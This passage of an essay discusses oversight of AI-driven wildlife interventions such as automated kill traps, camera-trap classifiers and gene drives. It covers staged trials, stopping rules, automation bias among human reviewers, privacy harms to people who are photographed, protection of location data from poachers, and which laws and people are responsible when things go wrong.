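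A sterility drive is attractive for wild animals' welfare because island mice would die out through a lack of births instead of by poison. Another possible target is the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living mammals. Wild Animal Initiative's strategist believes that gene drives and related techniques could already improve wild animals' welfare significantly, and complains that some opponents reject all technology in nature. That confidence is hard to reconcile with the same writer's view that scientists can't yet predict how interventions affect welfare. For example, with fewer screwworms, more fawns would survive, but some of them would later starve.

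A gene drive has all three problems of scale. The same construct spreads wherever the species breeds, and so does any mistake in it. It can enter areas that researchers meant to keep for comparison. It also keeps spreading after the project ends, unless the animals evolve resistance. Geneticists have designed drives that should die out after some generations, but in a field test they would have to rely on that design to stop the spread.

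A gene drive shows what full delegation means, even though it need not involve AI. After the release, nobody approves the next step, whereas an AI wildness creator could at least be switched off.

### Four cautious rules and what they cost

Most people who have thought about large interventions recommend some form of caution. Each cautious rule protects some animals but leaves others suffering while people follow it.

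**Delegation should start with small, enclosed or reversible actions.** Rowe favours small, reversible trials that scientists can study. The deworming project is a good example, because the researchers can stop giving the drug. But if it helps 10,000 mice out of 10 million, the other 99.9% get no benefit for now. Enclosure can also hide the most important effects, because a fence stops new animals moving in and a cage has no ecosystem.

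Making an intervention reversible can also make its benefits easier to lose. Governments cleared screwworm from North America by releasing sterile flies, which leave no descendants, so the effect lasts only as long as the releases keep working. The fly has since spread back through Central America into Mexico, where its larvae are again eating animals alive. A successful gene drive might have prevented its return.

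**One rule is to prefer actions that change few population sizes**, which Rowe calls "ecologically inert". Replacing a slow rat poison with a fast one that kills the same number of rats is close to inert, and managers can be fairly sure it helps. But the rule leaves out most of the animals that may be worst off, because nearly anything that saved large numbers of hatchlings or insect larvae would change the number of adults. Rowe admits that the safe actions available today are limited in scope, and that land-use policy, which could affect far more animals, would need much more research first.

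**Managers should keep some areas untreated for comparison.** Suppose they vaccinate animals in ten of twenty similar valleys and leave the others alone for five years. If the vaccine would have spared 1,000 animals a year in each valley, 50,000 animals get a painful disease that it would have prevented. If the vaccine instead harms animals at the same rate, leaving those valleys untreated spares 50,000. The loss from waiting is often much smaller, because there is seldom enough money to treat every valley in the first year. Managers can then choose the first ten by lottery without treating fewer animals than they otherwise would. A gene drive can spread into the untreated areas, so this comparison works only if the areas are isolated from each other, as islands are.

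**Waiting makes sense when delay loses little.** Suppose an action will do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm a year for 50 years, and ten years of research would show which. If managers wait for the research, they will act only if the action does good, and they will then get 40 years of benefit instead of 50.

| Type of action | Expected result of acting now | Expected result of waiting ten years |
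|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, 60% likely to be good | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Irreversible, 95% likely to be good | 4,500 | 3,800 |
| Managers can stop it after two years, 60% likely to be good | 2,920 | 2,400 |

In the first row, waiting is better even if the research has only a one-in-seven chance of giving an answer. In the third, managers should go ahead, because acting is the quickest way to find out. Waiting makes much more sense for gene drives than for deworming.

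The table also shows that if the action would have been good, the animals lose 1,000 units of welfare over ten years of waiting. All the animals alive at the start may have died by the end. Waiting is worth that loss only if somebody uses the time. One commenter on *WAI is starting phase 3 of field building* complained that after seven years and many millions of dollars, the organisation couldn't point to a single animal it had helped. A former employee replied with estimates of three to five years to find out whether preventing birds from hitting windows does good overall, five to eight for a rodent contraceptive that works at scale, and at most ten for a wildlife vaccine, if that works out. *A Database of Near-Term Interventions for Wild Animals* (Fischer, 2026) describes a project to collect measures that are available now or nearly so.

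Dates like these make it possible to tell caution from neglect. If nobody has tested the contraceptive by 2036, the delay will have harmed the rats and nobody will have learned anything from it.

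## Overseeing the system: trials, stopping rules, people affected and responsibility

Before anyone switches on a machine that acts on animals, its managers should write down what evidence would let it do more and what would make them switch it off. This would commit them in advance, much as a deadline for testing a contraceptive commits somebody to producing a result. They are unlikely to set these conditions fairly later, when they have spent the money and have a strong motive to explain away a bird's death.

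### From a written purpose to withdrawal

Many projects already follow parts of the procedure in the table. The full procedure suits a device that kills, but a project that only counts animals could use a lighter version based on wrong labels instead of wrong kills.

| Stage | What allows the next stage | What triggers a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written purpose and error limits | Agreement on the goal, the number of errors people will tolerate and who can halt the project | No agreement, or no way to count the errors |
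| 2. Test on old records | Errors within the limits at cameras that played no part in training | Too many errors with any important species |
| 3. Observation only | Disarmed devices at the real site would have stayed within the limits | A decision that would have killed a protected animal |
| 4. Limited live use | A few armed devices stay within the limits and catch enough of the target to be worthwhile | Wrong kills reach a number fixed in advance |
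| 5. Full use | Regular audits confirm the earlier results | Too many wrong kills, an untested software update or lost contact with the devices |
| 6. Audit | A fresh random sample shows errors still within the limits, so full use continues | Errors above the limits, or missing records |
| 7. Withdrawal | Staff fix the cause and start again at stage 3 | If the target species or the benefit has gone, the devices don't return |

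For the first stage, Ammar and colleagues recommend setting performance thresholds in advance, ideally with the people who will use the results. They also advise using separate thresholds for detections and decisions. To keep the survey sensitive, a trap could record every animal that scores above 20% as a possible rat, but fire only when the score is above 99%.

A Romanian project that warns villages about bears and wild boar has gone through several of these stages. The University of Cambridge's *Real-Time Wildlife Monitoring* reports that researchers trained and tested the project's models on six years of old camera-trap data. The team then ran live alerts for three months at two places near one village. According to Endangered Landscapes' *AI for wildlife monitoring*, the system sent correct alerts for nearly all the bears and boars that the cameras photographed, though it labelled a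 couple of very large boars as bears. This result leaves out animals that never triggered a camera. It also doesn't show whether the alerts reduced damage, which the project acknowledges it can learn only by working in more villages.

Observation can take longer than people expect. Suppose managers plan 40 rat traps on an island and will tolerate two wrong kills a year in total, or 0.05 per trap. They run the traps disarmed for three months, or ten trap-years, and the traps never select a wrong animal. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 0.3 per trap-year, or 12 wrong kills a year across all 40 traps. Ruling out any rate above the limit would take 60 trap-years, or 18 months with all 40 traps. Managers who can't wait that long could arm five traps first, since even at the higher rate these would kill only one or two wrong animals a year.

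The stopping number involves a similar trade-off. The table assumes that all 40 traps are armed and that wrong kills happen independently.

| Managers pause the traps after | Chance of a pause within a year if the true rate is 2 a year | Chance if the true rate is 4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| The third wrong kill | 32% | 76% |
| The fifth wrong kill | 5% | 37% |

The second rule rarely interrupts traps that are within the limit, but it usually fails to stop traps that kill at twice the limit. If the only harm from a pause is a few weeks of lost trapping, the first rule is better. If rats would eat hundreds of chicks in those weeks, the choice is harder, and managers should make it before the breeding season starts.

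Audits also need a fixed point of comparison. The Biological Records Centre's *Image recognition in iRecord* reports a second evaluation of the image-recognition tool on a British website for wildlife records. Accuracy was higher in 2026 than in 2022 for the vast majority of groups, but the evaluation couldn't establish why. The model had probably improved, it had more verified pictures to learn from, and users may have submitted better photographs. Running the new version on the old test pictures as well would separate the effect of changes in the software from the effect of changes in the photographs.

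Managers also need a plan for replacing the machine if they have to switch it off. If they have thrown out their ordinary traps and lost the staff who set them, they will be tempted to leave a faulty machine running because they have no other means of control.

### How often somebody has to look

If a trap kills the wrong animal once every two months on average and a ranger visits once a year, it will kill an average of six before anyone checks it. The expected number is the rate of wrong kills multiplied by the time between visits, so a visit every four months would reduce it to two and a monthly visit to a half. The 75 AI traps announced for the Heaphy Track need only a yearly visit. Nothing suggests that they make mistakes this often, but if they did, they would kill about 450 animals by mistake between visits.

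The ranger may also find no sign of a problem. If scavengers and decay make a carcass unrecognisable after a month, a ranger who visits once a year can find only the animals killed in the last month, 0.5 on average. The chance of finding no carcass is then about 61% (e^(−0.5)), even though the trap has killed six animals.

Devices that send pictures help staff monitor traps between visits. Mongabay's *Turning camera traps into real-time sentinels* (2025) describes a small computer that attaches to a camera trap and runs AI models on the spot, so staff don't have to wait until they can collect the images. A kill trap should also send a daily message to confirm that it is working, because a broken transmitter otherwise looks the same as a trap that has caught nothing. The strongest safeguard is a trap that locks after each kill until a person has checked the picture. Each trap can then kill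 at most one wrong animal before someone reviews it, however rarely rangers visit, but it catches nothing while it is locked.

### Why a person in the loop may not help

Someone who checks the pictures can still miss the AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a medical experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

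There is less direct evidence from ecology. *Applying deep learning to right whale photo identification* warns that a high confidence score could lead people to accept a false match between two whales, and urges data managers to keep verifying matches independently. The worry is reasonable, but it isn't a measured result. An ecologist who knows a site well may resist bad suggestions better than a radiologist using an unfamiliar tool, or may be more bored and check less carefully.

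The design of the review task also affects how many errors people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. Image-labelling programs could have the same problem if accepting "fallow deer" takes one click and changing it to "roe deer" takes five. A simple remedy is to let reviewers reject a label without naming the right species.

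Reviewers may also stop looking for what the machine missed. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), 18 clinicians who saw suggested labels added fewer of their own than before, without realising it. This matters most where software hides anything it classifies as empty.

Too many alerts make all this worse. If 19 out of 20 alerts are false, a ranger who ignores every one is right 95% of the time. Birdwatchers using Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds by sound, already cause a similar overload. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* reports that when people rely on the app alone, volunteer reviewers at the sightings database eBird face a flood of unexpected and sometimes doubtful records. Time pressure is also a problem. In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), it moved people's judgments closer to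 the AI's, though people with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

That experience may become scarcer. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* warns that accurate validation isn't guaranteed when ecologists spend less time in the field. The American Ornithological Society's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* describes 144 paired bird counts from 2023, in which people made 382 detections and the Merlin app made 222. The app also reported 12 species that weren't there. An agency that replaced its birdwatchers with Merlin would have had fewer records and, after a few years, probably nobody able to spot such mistakes.

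Human reviewers also make mistakes. In *Man versus machine*, a study of camera-trap images, the AI classified pictures more accurately than people did. The people seem to have missed animals mostly because they were tired, bored or rushing. Review can even make results worse. Suppose a program gets 50 of 1,000 labels wrong. A reviewer corrects half of these but also changes 3% of the 950 correct labels to wrong ones. About 54 labels are now wrong, more than before the review. A blind check of a random sample by a second expert would reveal this.

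Some devices, such as a bear deterrent that triggers within milliseconds or a trap with an animal's head inside it, have to act before a ranger could review the decision. People can oversee these devices only beforehand, by setting limits and testing, and afterwards, by checking what happened. Projects that describe this as having a human in the loop give false reassurance.

### The British Bat Survey

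Ammar and colleagues offer the fullest roadmap for using AI responsibly in applied ecology. Its six principles cover testing, transparency and legal compliance, the quality of online evidence, unequal access and performance, community authority over data, and using technology in proportion to the question. For devices that process recordings in the field, they call for minimum logs, rules on what to keep and a record of what the device discards. They also want auditors to have ready access, even where a company won't publish its model.

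The organisers of the British Bat Survey begin with the question they want to answer and calculate how many recordings they need to answer it. They get permission from landowners, keep only some of the audio and filter out some frequencies to record less human speech. Experts checking the software's labels concentrate on rare and difficult species, and the calls they verify help improve the software. Peer-reviewed annual reports document the methods and any changes to them.

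The survey is a good model for monitoring, but it is an easy case because its results are only used to track national trends, so a wrong label rarely causes immediate harm. The roadmap's checklist has no stopping rule or plan for withdrawal, and a trap needs both. It also spreads responsibility over researchers, charities, government agencies, funders, journals and policymakers. All of them can help, but with so many involved, each can easily assume that another is checking.

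People seem to check data more carefully when someone must answer for it. *Ecologists are leaving the field as AI moves in* (Irish Times, 2026) describes a bat survey in which the consultancy Scott Cawley used AI to pick out clips from 47 hours of footage. The team then checked the results by hand, partly because an ecologist has to defend every data point in planning applications and court reviews. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no such effect. One firm's practice is weak evidence, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability.

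### Who controls the checking in West Arnhem

At Warddeken in northern Australia, Indigenous rangers kept control of the checking when they adopted MegaDetector. Morse (2026), in *Indigenous rangers play key role in critical wildlife monitoring*, reports that extensive consultation on safeguards took place before the adoption. Suzanna Nabulwad, a senior ranger, stresses the need to talk to elders about using technology in the right way on their land. The rangers also decide how to use the results in managing the land.

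The program removed about four-fifths of the images from review, but the rangers' processing time per fortnight fell by only a fifth. The total saving may be much larger, because the work also took two months instead of six. If the fortnightly averages applied throughout each period, total processing time fell from roughly 680 hours to 180. The rangers spent more time identifying species and working on language documentation, newsletters, videos and workshops. Managers who measured only the cost per image might have cut the rangers' jobs instead.

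Cara Penton, an ecologist on the project, says its data are "strong" because people took part in collecting, verifying and processing them. Taking part gives people a reason to trust the results and a way to correct them, but it doesn't show them what the program filtered out. If rangers checked 3,000 of the roughly 750,000 rejected images and found no animals, the rest could still include about 750 pictures of animals.

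Mongabay's *AI-centered conservation efforts can only be ethical if Indigenous people help lead* (2026) argues for building AI with Indigenous partners instead of for them. It also argues for Indigenous data sovereignty, meaning that communities control data about themselves and their land. Ammar and colleagues recommend two sets of principles that can conflict over that control. The FAIR principles favour sharing, because they require data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) give communities a say in whether to share at all. If elders don't want outsiders to know where an animal lives, an open database of its locations would satisfy FAIR but breach CARE.

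Projects should ask for consent to train a model on a community's data separately, before training starts. *Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* (2026) points out that it is difficult to trace or remove data from a trained model. A community that withdraws its photographs from a database may therefore be unable to remove what a model has already learned from them.

### People in the pictures

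Wildlife-monitoring cameras and drones have been misused around Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India, where the researcher Trishant Simlai interviewed 270 local people over 14 months. The University of Cambridge reported in 2024 that forest rangers deliberately flew drones over women to frighten them out of the forest, although the women had a legal right to gather firewood and other resources there. Somebody also posted to local social media groups a camera-trap photograph of a woman relieving herself. Villagers responded by destroying nearby camera traps, according to Inquirer's *Wildlife monitoring tech used to harass, spy on women in India* (2024).

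The cameras did harm even when nobody misused the pictures. Women in the forest sing and talk loudly to keep tigers and elephants away, but near cameras they became quieter because they didn't know who was listening. This clearly put them at greater risk of attack. A tiger later killed one of the women Simlai had interviewed, though nobody can say that a camera caused her death.

People can cause these harms with ordinary photographs, but software that finds the pictures of people among a million images makes such misuse much easier. The same software can also protect people by deleting those pictures inside the camera, though with a recall of 97% it would miss about 1,000 out of 33,000. A project therefore also needs limits on who can open the files, a date for deleting them, and someone outside the forest department to whom villagers can complain. In some places, it will be better to put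 up no cameras and ask people what they have seen.

Members of South Africa's horizon scan write in Stuff that communities who feel watched may sabotage equipment and oppose conservation altogether. Destroyed cameras leave gaps in the records from the places where people and animals meet most often.

### Hiding rare animals from poachers

A record of a rare animal can help poachers find it as well as rangers. After scientists described the cave gecko *Goniurosaurus luii* from southern China in 1999, collectors wiped it out at the site named in the description. AI adds to this risk by producing far more records, sometimes within seconds.

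Databases often protect sensitive species by blurring their locations. Near the equator, rounding coordinates to a tenth of a degree hides an animal somewhere in a square about 11 kilometres across, an area of roughly 120 square kilometres. But a habitat model may undo much of this protection. If only 2% of the square suits the species, a poacher with a good habitat map needs to search only 2.4 square kilometres. Projects should therefore decide how much to blur a location based on how much suitable habitat the blurred area contains.

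Live alerts are riskier still, because they show where an animal is now. Delaying public records by several months makes them mostly useless for hunting an animal that moves around, but collectors could still use them to find an orchid or a gecko that stays put. Ammar and colleagues mention stolen field devices as a security risk, and an unencrypted memory card could contain a year of rhino photographs with times and places. Publishing rhino records openly would be reckless, although open publication works well for most of the British Bat Survey's records.

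### Which laws apply

Laws on poisons, traps and protected species apply whether a person or a program selects the animal. Each covers a different part of the problem, and none of the laws described here was written for AI traps that fire on their own.

Pesticide laws cover the poison in a Felixer. In Australia, the national regulator must register a pesticide product or issue a permit before people can use it. Regulators assess the chemical, the dose and the directions for use. A Felixer's risk to native animals also depends on its software and on which animals live nearby, and a software update can change that risk. An approval covers updates and sites only if the regulator thinks to add conditions on them.

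Trap laws mostly concern how an animal dies or how long it is held. In England and Wales, the Pests Act 1954 generally allows only approved types of spring trap. Welfare tests of kill traps measure how quickly the target animal loses consciousness, but they don't measure how often a camera mistakes a kea for a possum. New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act 1999 requires people to inspect live-capture traps every day. It sets no inspection interval for kill traps, so checking them only once a year can be lawful.

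General welfare laws often leave out free-living wild animals. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 in England and Wales protects a fox or badger only while it is under human control, for instance in a trap. The Act may not cover a wild animal that a device poisons as it walks past, although other laws on poisons and wildlife could still apply.

Protected-species laws are stronger. The EU's Habitats Directive bans the deliberate killing of strictly protected animals. In a 2006 case about fox snares in Spain that might catch otters, the EU's Court of Justice held that "deliberate" includes accepting the possibility of a capture or killing. A manager who has measured how often a trap selects otters, and arms it anyway, may well meet that definition. The Directive also requires governments to monitor accidental killings of these species. The common European hedgehog does not have these protections under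 the Directive.

The EU AI Act does more to protect people recorded by cameras than animals killed by automated systems. Ammar and colleagues cite it as already mandating safety, protection of rights and transparency, but its strictest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, border control and some police work. Identifying or killing wildlife isn't on the list. A camera network that recognises poachers' faces could be, as could software that helps police predict who will offend. Providers of high-risk systems must design them for human oversight, taking account of the risk of automation bias, and must report serious incidents, including serious harm to the environment. A trap outside the high-risk category could kill a protected bird without triggering the reporting duty.

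If a trap misidentifies and kills a common native mammal, there may be no specific duty to report the death or publish the error rate. There may also be no such duty when a program recommends a disastrous fishing quota. Anyone seeking redress would usually have to challenge a public agency's decision or show that somebody was negligent.

### Who answers for a bad outcome

Chapman and colleagues explain why negligence would be hard to prove. Suppose a fish stock collapses after officials follow quotas from a reinforcement-learning program. A claimant would have to show that the harm was a foreseeable result of careless conduct. The developer could reply that the program learned its own policy by interacting with its environment, so nobody could have foreseen the result. Courts already struggle with foreseeability in environmental cases, even when people made all the decisions.

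The defence that a harm was unforeseeable is weaker for a program that stops learning before anyone uses it, because the developer can test the exact policy that officials will follow. A staged trial weakens it further. If the trial's written limit allows two wrong kills a year, nobody can later call the second one unforeseeable. But this also gives suppliers a reason not to measure their error rates, since a supplier that never did may find it easier to claim ignorance.

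Responsibility also depends on who framed the problem. Chapman and colleagues distinguish the power to make a decision, the power to set its agenda and the power to shape what people take for granted. In a fishery, one group may choose between large catches and steady ones after a software company has decided that the program can set only yearly quotas. The program then never offers temporary closures, and people may stop thinking of them. The company has made part of the decision, even though elected officials sign the quota.

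Chapman and colleagues propose involving affected communities in framing the problem and auditing the program, using open software with documented training, and working with environmental lawyers to settle who is responsible. They acknowledge that such programs were mostly still proposals in 2022, so the fishery case is hypothetical. Openness has since become harder. The University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on ‘black-box’ tools they cannot control or fully understand* reports that ecologists increasingly use tools they often can't inspect or verify.

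Even with a closed program, people can divide the duties before anything goes wrong. For a trap, the supplier should be responsible for the stated error rate and for warning users about updates. The land manager should be responsible for the site, the threshold and the time between visits, and the regulator for the conditions on the permit. A ranger who had ten seconds to check an alert, on a day when the system sent 200, shouldn't be blamed for the system's errors.

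A permit could make these duties binding. It could name the approved software version, set the longest interval between visits, require a picture of every animal the trap kills, and give one named person outside the supplier the power to stop the trap. It should also require a published error rate, so that a supplier can't gain an advantage in court by failing to test.
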